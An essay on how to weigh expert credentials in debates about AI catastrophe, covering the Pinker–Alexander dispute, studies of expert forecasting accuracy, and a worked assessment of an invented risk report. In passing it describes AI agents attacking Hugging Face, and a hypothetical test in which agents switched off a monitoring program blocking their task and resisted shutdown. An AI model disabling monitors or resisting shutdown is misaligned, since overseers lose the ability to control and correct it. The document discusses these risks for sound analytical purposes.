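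Someone who writes about AI catastrophe is unlikely to have contributory expertise in six fields, but can reasonably be expected to have interactional expertise in most of them. Only people in a field can test for it, however. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* thought Pinker had failed the test, and were surprised that he had argued about AI risk for years without showing that he knew its core concepts, such as instrumental convergence. One quoted his remark about people imagining that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The argument he was attacking holds that power would be useful to an AI whatever its goal, so it doesn't depend on any such lust.

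This complaint about Pinker's knowledge is more useful than a remark about his degree because it also identifies a gap in his reasoning. But the commenters belonged to the community he was criticising, so while they could reliably judge whether he understood their argument, they were much less reliable judges of whether the argument is good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no degree and never attended high school. Collins and Evans would not exclude him as an expert for that. One of their examples is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl landed there in 1986. Government scientists fenced sheep into test plots. The farmers, who had no scientific qualifications, warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in, and the scientists later abandoned the trials for that reason.

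Yudkowsky helped to found the study of AI alignment, and he co-wrote an early paper on how to build an AI that would let people correct it or shut it down. He therefore has contributory expertise in that subject. Unlike him, though, the farmers could see from their sheep every season whether they were right. Being able to do a field's work also doesn't make the field's claims true, since a skilled astrologer can do everything astrology requires.

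### Boundary work and trespassing

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary work" for a profession's efforts to define who counts as a competent speaker. In one of his cases, established scholars in nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept university posts from phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Phrenology was wrong, but excluding its supporters was not evidence against it.

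A small example from October 2026 involves Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. His opponent, Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, describes the dispute in *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F**king Stupid”*. Hutchins posted a screenshot of a tweet by Shapira as proof of "how deeply unserious these people are", refused to appear on the show and blocked him. Refusing a debate doesn't make Hutchins wrong, and a malware specialist knows more than a podcaster about whether software can break out of a test environment. But Hutchins also doubted that superintelligence is physically possible, and his knowledge of malware helps little with that question.

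The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack competence. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, did this when he promoted large doses of vitamin C. Ballantyne adds that many questions belong to several fields at once, and that an expert in one of them still trespasses if she settles the whole question alone. By that standard, nearly everyone who publishes an estimate of extinction risk from AI is trespassing, including those who put the risk at zero. Ballantyne thinks that trespassers who recognise what they are doing should usually become less confident. They can also ask specialists to check the parts outside their own field, and a report can publish the specialists' comments.

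### Two prizewinners against a third

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses that risk, so readers can't use the award to decide whom to believe.

Counting the three prizewinners' opinions does not help much either. Suppose a prizewinner is 1.5 times as likely to call the danger serious when it is serious as when it is not, and 1.5 times as likely to dismiss it when it is not serious as when it is. If the three judged independently, two warnings and one dismissal would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5, or 1.5. A reader who initially put the chance of serious danger at 10% would raise it to about 14%. If Bengio had followed Hinton, his warning would add no evidence, so the ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate would stay at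 10%.

The experts' reasons are more informative than their number. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that engineers will choose what AI systems aim for, and that safety will improve along with the technology, as it did with jet engines. Hinton replies with the argument from instrumental convergence, and adds that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. An outsider can follow both arguments, and neither depends much on the mathematics of neural networks, for which the two men won their prize.

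News coverage often assumes that the people who make AI must know best about it. Ball recounts that when Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, the presenter could respond only with astonishment. Ball objects to the assumption and cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how the news establishes who counts as an expert on AI. If this objection is sound, it also applies to LeCun's reassurance.

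People who doubt AI risk may still consider the arguments for it out of respect for those who make them. *Existential Risk?*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares current fears to old panics about elevators and recorded sound. But the columnist felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, especially because of "the high regard I have for some who think AI does pose this risk". The columnist's opinion nevertheless stayed the same.

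### Pinker against Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Neither man is a machine-learning researcher, so both were trespassing by Ballantyne's definition. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards put-downs and depends on who is in the audience.

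Much of the quarrel between Alexander and Pinker was about standing. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or sharing posts that said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker denied ever insulting Alexander and insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He was right, but he had not always observed the difference. In the 2023 passage he objected to long chains of dubious assumptions, which is a criticism of reasons, but he also mentioned that the people making them overlapped in "membership" with the rationalist and effective altruism movements. In an open letter, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and contrasted it with Pinker's status as a leading public intellectual.

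Pinker also argues that intelligence is not a quantity that can rise without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way and that the same process will produce its successors. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering.

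The study supports Alexander on the first half of Pinker's claim. He can expect the next model to be better across the board even if a single factor appears only because larger models with more training do better at everything, much as vocabulary and shoe size rise together among schoolchildren. The study does not refute the second half. If a plan to kill everyone depends on undiscovered facts about disease, a more intelligent system would still have to run the experiments, and the study does not show how quickly it could.

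Alexander also brought up Pinker's record. In 2023, when AI models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker doubted that they would improve exponentially. He has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. This is a fair reason to trust Pinker's forecasts of AI progress less, but a much weaker reason to trust Alexander's forecast of extinction, because Alexander's better record is also about progress.

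Some of the objections in this and similar disputes are easier to check than others.

| Objection | What it is aimed at | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People who fear AI live strangely | Standing | Nothing about AI |
| AI insiders know little biology | Standing | A biologist's review of the scenario |
| The critic does not know the main concepts | Standing | Whether his argument still works once he takes them into account |
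| The critic's past forecasts failed | Standing | A comparison of both sides' forecasts on the same questions |
| Intelligence is not a single quantity | Reasons | Whether different abilities improve together |
| The argument piles up doubtful assumptions | Reasons | Separate evidence for each assumption |

In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Jesse Singal calls the first of these "The Weirdo Argument" and thinks it is no reason to discount anyone's claims. His example is a *New York Times* column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who argued that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders doesn't mean they have seen alarming evidence, since rationalists always talk about AI that way. Singal admits to donating to effective altruist causes and knowing some of the people involved.

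Newport's point is stronger than Singal allows. If rationalists would give the same warning whatever they saw at work, their warning is no better as evidence than one issued for marketing, even if they live conventional lives. Critics would still need to address any evidence they publish separately. Newport then cited Jensen Huang of Nvidia as one of the people who are calmer about AI, and Singal reasonably replies that hardly anyone has more to lose from public alarm.

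By November the two men disagreed less about what to do than the tone of their letters suggested. Hollis Robbins's satire of the dispute, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and favours careful engineering with independent oversight. Alexander also wants international agreements to slow development. They still disagree sharply about the probability of extinction. Alexander has put it at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points".

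### AI safety researchers as a community

Readers who doubt a person's credentials may look instead at the group that trained and funded him. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine how AI safety researchers produce and spread knowledge. They trace how the ideas of effective altruism (trying to do the most good per dollar or hour), existential risk, and AI safety drew several groups together. They also describe four activities that sustain the resulting community: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Large donations have paid for much of this work.

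Forums, career advice, prizes and grants can reinforce one another. A student might meet the argument for AI risk on a forum, choose a career on the advice of an organisation that ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, win an essay prize, and take a job funded by a foundation with the same priorities. Her colleagues will often have followed the same path, so their judgments are likely to be correlated.

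But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their work cannot show that AI safety is more inward-looking than other fields. Economics also selects and rewards people through graduate schools, grants and prizes. Mainstream computer science is not a neutral standard of comparison either. The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the two editors argue more broadly that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what can be said in computer science publications.

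In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected to who was setting the agenda. They wrote that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that a mainly technical programme could not answer the most important questions, because the dangers of an AI system also depend on the people and institutions that use it. The table of six fields supports their argument, since several steps in the *AI 2027* ending depend on politics and economics.

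Defining the field can itself be boundary work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simplest definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They defend it against two habits they find among AI safety researchers and organisations, describing the field's goal as preventing future catastrophes and treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. Both habits push people who study bias, privacy or misinformation to the edge of the field. People who work on present harms also exclude others when they dismiss anyone who worries about future harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction to the pause letter as a sign of a new identity-based conflict, in which people side with a group instead of weighing each risk.

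Members and defenders of the community reply that universities neglected the subject, so anyone who wanted to study it had to go elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* accepts part of this argument, saying that the separate ecosystem shed academia's baggage, though perhaps also some of its strengths. The worry also predates effective altruism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that more capable machines could bring the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes.

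Defenders can also point to criticism that the community has invited. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was not reviewed by a journal before its release, but he published outside reviewers' comments and their probabilities of catastrophe, which ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Few journals reveal that much disagreement among referees. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave both first prizes to essays that challenged arguments for alarm. One winner argued that market prices did not reflect an expectation of transformative AI soon, and the other disputed the use of human evolution as evidence for a sudden, dangerous jump in AI ability. These examples are evidence that the community doesn't reward only agreement, but they don't show how far the critics changed anyone's mind.

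Since Jacob Coxon's resignation, the most common charge against people who warn about AI has been about their funding. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes social media accounts that accuse them of running a "bought-and-paid-for" influence campaign. He grants that many of the groups giving these warnings are well funded and deserve scepticism, but argues that industry insiders with their own motives are promoting the accusation. If both sides have paid advocates, their funding doesn't help a reader choose between them.

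### An official report and a private one

Governments have tried to make up for the lack of a credential in AI risk by assembling a panel. After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, Bengio agreed to chair the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Independent experts write the report, and more than a hundred worked on the second edition. Reviewers from companies and civil society comment on drafts, as does an advisory panel whose members are nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations.

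The AI report's writers keep control of its text. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policy makers line by line. A government that nominates a panellist to the AI report therefore helps choose a reviewer but does not agree to every sentence.

Bengio is a vocal advocate, which could make sceptics distrust the result. The choice of other contributors partly reduces that risk. The senior advisers for the first full edition included Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu, Alondra Nelson, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of claims about imminent catastrophe. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey, was also a senior adviser.

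The 2026 edition does not offer a single extinction estimate, and contributors with such different views could not have agreed on one. It reports that experts differ widely on how likely AI is to escape human control. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to do so but are improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also lists gaps in the evidence for each risk and recommends no particular policy.

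| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 100 experts | Five people, published by a small private group |
| Choice of reviewers | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | The authors invited them |
| Disagreement | Describes the range of expert opinion | One story with two endings, with the authors' own forecasts given separately |
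| Claims about the future | Mostly general, with few dates | Dated events and numbers |

The official process makes a fringe opinion less likely to appear as the view of the field, so a civil servant who wants to know what specialists agree on should start there. But a text that has to satisfy a hundred contributors tends to contain claims that few of them would dispute, which leaves readers little to check later. *AI 2027*, by contrast, was specific enough for titotal to find its errors.

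A large panel is also slow. The second edition appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and anyone who relied on it in August was missing the most relevant incident of the year. The attack did not refute the judgment that current systems could not permanently escape control, because OpenAI contained the agents.

Bengio also backed *AI 2027*, so the two documents are less independent than their origins suggest. A reader who takes both seriously because of his name is counting the same expert twice.

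## Whether status predicts accuracy, and how to judge a report without it

Relying on a famous name would matter less if eminent people were reliably more accurate. Goldman distinguishes experts, who have many true beliefs about a subject and can answer new questions in it, from reputational experts, who are widely believed to be experts. Researchers can measure how closely reputation and expertise are related by asking specialists questions that have definite answers and comparing each person's errors with their standing.

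### Tests on scientists

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops held in 2010 for 123 people who worked on subjects such as plant quarantine, public health and frog biology. Participants briefly described their careers, then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected each person, including themselves, to answer test questions on the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed them and answered again. The organisers took the correct answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and official databases.

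People's ratings of how well they would do correlated closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), even in workshops where most participants had never met. The table shows how well colleagues' ratings predicted errors. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people made smaller errors.

| Workshop | People analysed | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
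|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant, but the groups were small. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the risk analysts' result fell just short. The average across the six workshops, with larger ones weighted more heavily, is about −0.18 after discussion, which is also just short of significance. If that figure is right, reputation accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's errors. Reputation may therefore be weakly linked to accuracy, but not strongly enough to help much in choosing whom to believe.

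Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was about as good as, or better than, the best-regarded person's in all but one workshop. However, they compared that person's answers before the discussion with the group's answers after it, which gave the group an advantage.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) instead asked 76 people to estimate quantities in the near future, such as the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count on one reef. They scored 13 questions when the data arrived. Participants gave a best guess and a range, which the team adjusted so that it should contain the truth 80% of the time. The team used these ranges to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

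The 41 participants with the title Professor or Doctor did not do clearly better than the rest. Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had not, and their ranges contained the truth about two more times out of thirteen. The number of publications made no difference. The team compared people on about ten attributes, so one apparent advantage could easily be due to chance.

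Recommendations from colleagues were also a poor guide to accuracy. None of the most accurate participants had a recommendation from another participant, though only 19 of the 76 had one. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts, but women's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have, compared with 61% for men's. This does not prove that the recommendations were biased, because women gave somewhat wider ranges and the share of women in the field was unknown.

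For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 cancer researchers whether independent laboratories would reproduce the results of published experiments. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of eminence based on how many papers someone has published and how often others cite them, were somewhat more accurate, but those who knew the specific topic best were less accurate.

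The researchers' forecasts were poor overall. The study used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, but the researchers averaged 0.40. All five attempts with known results had failed, and the eminent researchers had been more pessimistic. They may have been better judges, or they may just have expected more failures, which would have worsened their scores if all five had succeeded.

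### Tetlock's famous forecasters

The best-known test covers politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for forecasts in a project that ran for almost twenty years. His book *Expert Political Judgment* explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and that the experts rated how likely each was.

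Tetlock concluded that it made "virtually no difference" to forecasters' accuracy whether they had doctorates, policy experience or many years in their profession, according to a summary by Marquette Law School. The more famous experts were less accurate. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* reports that Tetlock also found experts in demand to be more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

The media may cause this pattern by choosing confident people. A producer who wants a lively interview will prefer a guest with one strong story to a guest who lists four possibilities. If so, viewers will hear from worse forecasters more often, even if appearing on television doesn't make anyone a worse forecaster.

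This applies more directly to commentators whom broadcasters invite for their strong views on AI than to scientists famous for their research. It also concerns only forecasts, and experts offer more than that. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures. An eminent scientist may therefore be worth hearing on which dangers to investigate, even if her probability estimates are no better than anyone else's.

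### The AI forecasts that have come due

The 2022 tournament on existential risk provides the closest test of people who forecast AI disasters. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

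Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability they put on what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
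| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result alone favors the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the evidence, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' median forecasts for the cost of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air were further off than the superforecasters'.

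Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks. The scores are therefore no reason to favor the extinction estimates of either the participants who were worried about AI or those who were not. But they do not show that the estimates are equally good, or that forecasting skill is useless for distant events. Participants differed so little in accuracy that a modest relationship would have been hard to detect.

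The questions were also poor practice for judging extinction risk. Many concerned things that change slowly or rare events that did not happen, and individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change. That rule gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and it would be right until the year extinction happened. Tournament questions also need precise wording so that organisers can score them, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that real situations are much messier.

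The underestimate of AI progress is more relevant. Someone who considered extinction unlikely mainly because she expected slow progress should now raise her estimate. But the superforecasters also had other reasons for doubt, since they stayed far less worried than the AI experts even when the organisers asked both groups to assume that AI could replace human labour by 2070. Faster progress is a reason for them to move towards the experts' view, but it does not settle what a very capable AI would do.

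More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. That too would be evidence about AI's capabilities, not about whether people would lose control of it.

### What credentials are still good for

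Most of these studies compared specialists with each other, but a credential may be more useful for telling a specialist from someone who knows little about the subject. In the tournament, members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

The gap probably overstates the value of training, since tournament participants had months to work on their forecasts and competed for prizes. Superforecasters also did as well as the domain experts despite lacking their credentials. The gap is still a good reason not to replace specialists with just anyone.

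Standing also predicts accuracy better where feedback comes quickly, as it does for fire commanders and for the weather forecasters whom Burgman and colleagues mention. An AI report may include claims that specialists can test as quickly. A security specialist who regularly tries to break into computer systems soon finds out whether an attack works, so her standing is reasonable evidence about whether an AI system could carry out the same attack, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will take over the world by 2040.

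Reputation can help a careful reader. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, judge whether 25 social science findings would hold up when others repeated the studies. Most measures of experience did not predict accuracy, though knowledge of statistics did somewhat. The more accurate participants mentioned the reputation of a journal, author or field more often. Sometimes they used it as a reason for distrust, as when one called research on subtle "priming" particularly suspect. This part of the study was exploratory, and a few strong participants could have produced the pattern, but it suggests that knowing which fields produce reliable results is more useful than relying on a researcher's title.

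### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

These results help to show how much weight each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence deserves when experts disagree.

| Kind of evidence | What to look for in a risk report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Answers to the best objections, including ones by named critics | The author decides which objections to include |
| Agreement among experts | Specialists who examined the claim separately, and those who declined to back it | People with the same sources often make the same mistakes |
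| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | Training in the field of each particular claim | Rank within a field says little about accuracy |
| Interests | What the author and the critics each stand to gain | Both sides may gain something |
| Track record | Dated forecasts on similar questions, including the failures | Success on short-run questions may not carry over to distant ones |

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose between experts: judging the question oneself or judging the people. It calls the first extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. That is true of a technical risk argument as a whole, but a reader who checks the claims she can, or finds someone who already has, needs to judge people only on the remaining claims.

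### Hiding the name

The simplest way to limit status bias is to assess a report before learning who wrote it. A colleague can remove the cover, biography and recommendations, and the reader can write down her estimate before seeing them. If she then moves from 10% to 25%, she has given the author's status a likelihood ratio of 3, and she can ask whether the author's record justifies that figure.

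The finance journal's experiment with Vernon Smith's name gives good reason to expect a difference, but hiding names has drawbacks. It discards whatever a good record indicates about data the reader cannot check, so she should look at the name eventually. Specialists may also recognise a well-known author's arguments even when the name is hidden.

In the Reef study, experts chose code names, and the organisers showed each group its members' estimates without saying who had made them. A newcomer could therefore disagree with a professor without knowing it. The study had no comparison group that saw real names, so it cannot show how much hiding names helped.

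### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Goldman compares a novice choosing between experts to a juror choosing between eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how well each can see. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a comparable test for experts. Before estimating the unknown quantity, the experts answer "seed" questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts do not.

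For each seed question, an expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one, so over many questions it should fall outside the range about 10% of the time. The method scores how well each expert's answers match these probabilities and how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get that expert's weight. An expert therefore can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges or narrow ranges that usually miss the true value.

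Suppose a prizewinner's ranges miss the truth on 10 of 20 questions, when about 2 misses would be normal. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 7 times in a million, so the method would give the prizewinner almost no weight. It would give far more weight to a junior researcher who missed 2 and gave reasonably narrow ranges. Wintle and colleagues used the same idea when they tested whether people who did well on a preliminary quiz would judge research findings more accurately.

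For AI catastrophe, the main difficulty is finding good seed questions. Organisers could ask about unpublished safety tests, next year's benchmark scores or the number of security incidents in the next six months. Experts' answers would help to weight their judgements on the parts of an argument that concern those topics. But the tournament's results give no reason to think the answers would identify who is right about extinction.

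Experts may also refuse to take a test that could embarrass them. Only one of 124 people declined to give estimates for Burgman and colleagues, but famous scientists with more to lose might be less willing.

### Estimating privately, then talking

Burgman's workshops, the Reef study and Wintle's all used versions of a method that the last two call IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

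1. Each person studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For a quantity, they also say how confident they are that the range contains the truth.
2. The organiser shows everyone the estimates, and the group discusses why they differ.
3. Each person privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organiser averages the second estimates, so nobody has to agree to a group answer.

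The private first estimate stops people from following whoever speaks first, and the discussion lets them share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. One person in the Reef study guessed that divers would count 60 starfish in each two-minute search, then realised the mistake and changed the answer to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six of Burgman's workshops. In the Reef study, 36 of the 44 people who changed their best guesses became more accurate, as did 20 of the 25 people in Wintle's study. No group revised its estimates without feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from simply thinking again.

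A panel can be small. The Reef study's groups of five to nine did about as well on average as all 58 remaining participants combined, as one would expect if people's errors overlap. The study took five weeks and used little more than a conference call, email and electronic forms.

The same method may help much less with an extinction estimate. The Reef participants answered questions about measurable quantities, and some had misread them. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the sceptics and the concerned group understood each other's arguments well and still hardly changed their views. A panel is therefore likely to be more useful if it estimates the separate steps of a risk argument, where someone may know a relevant fact that the others have missed.

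### A worked assessment of an invented report

Suppose the civil servant receives a second report, which gives a 20% chance that AI systems outside human control will kill at least a million people by 2046. A colleague removes the cover and the recommendations. The civil servant reads the summary and lists five main claims. Each of the last three depends on the earlier ones being true.

| Claim | Report's probability | How to check it |
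|---|---|---|
| AI agents can now do programming jobs that take a skilled person a full day | Treated as fact | Look up independent measurements |
| In the author's laboratory test, 12 of 40 agents switched off a monitoring program that was blocking their task | Treated as fact | Repeat the test |
| By 2035, agents will run essential services such as power grids without human approval | 80% | Partly, by following what companies and regulators do |
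| Some agents will escape control and resist shutdown for months | 50% | Partly, through tests and smaller incidents |
| The damage will kill at least a million people | 50% | Only by examining the proposed causes of death |

The last three probabilities multiply to 20%. The first two claims are the easiest to check, but they only support the later claims and aren't part of the calculation. The report could therefore be right about both and still greatly overstate the danger.

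Next she looks for people who have tested the claims. Independent measurements confirm the first. A university team has repeated the monitoring test with less pressing instructions, and 4 of its 40 agents switched the program off. So the behaviour is real, but how often it occurs seems to depend on the agents' instructions. Nobody has tested the claim about essential services. The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim about escape, but OpenAI contained its agents, which is evidence against months of resistance. A public health specialist tells her that the chapter on deaths assumes hospitals would have no backup power for weeks.

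She has waited until now to look at the cover, which has six endorsements. Two are from the author's own staff. Three, including one from a Nobel laureate in chemistry, are from people who tell her they read only the summary. The sixth is from an independent security researcher who ran the monitoring test and got the published result. So one independent endorser checked the second claim, but none checked the argument for the report's main conclusion.

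In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's principle that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent, so a reader should not automatically dismiss the two staff members' endorsements. She asks whether either could have refused to endorse the report and whether anyone on the staff did refuse. If the answer to both is no, the endorsements add very little.

She then asks five specialists to estimate the three uncertain steps privately. On escape, they answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%, an average of about 14%. In the discussion, it turns out that the person who said 40% had counted any escape, even one lasting a few minutes. That person changes the answer to 18% and the others keep theirs, so the average falls to 10%. The panel also settles on 60% for agents running essential services and 10% for a million deaths if agents escape. She adds 0.4 percentage points for routes to disaster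 that the report does not describe:

(0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1) + 0.004 = 0.01

Her estimate is 1%, a twentieth of the report's 20%. It is still a judgment, and the specialists' disagreement over escape alone would move it between about 0.5% and 1.5%. But she can explain where it came from, and a critic can challenge any part of it. She can also recommend action without accepting the report's figure, since a 1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 deaths on average.

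Finally, she writes down what would change her mind, before any of it happens.

| New evidence | Figure she would change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Other teams repeat the monitoring test under ordinary working conditions, and about 30% of agents still switch the program off | Escape, from 10% to 30% | 2.2% |
| Agents escape, and their operators fail to shut them down within a month | Escape, from 10% to 60% | 4.0% |
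| By 2030, the main countries require human approval for AI decisions in essential services | Agents running those services, from 60% to 20% | 0.6% |
| A second Nobel laureate recommends the report without checking it | None | 1.0% |

A real escape would probably make her raise the other figures too, so 4% may be too low for that case. She can do more about the monitoring test than about any other item. Repeating it would cost little compared with the policies the report recommends, and the result could more than double her estimate, so she advises her minister to pay for it first.
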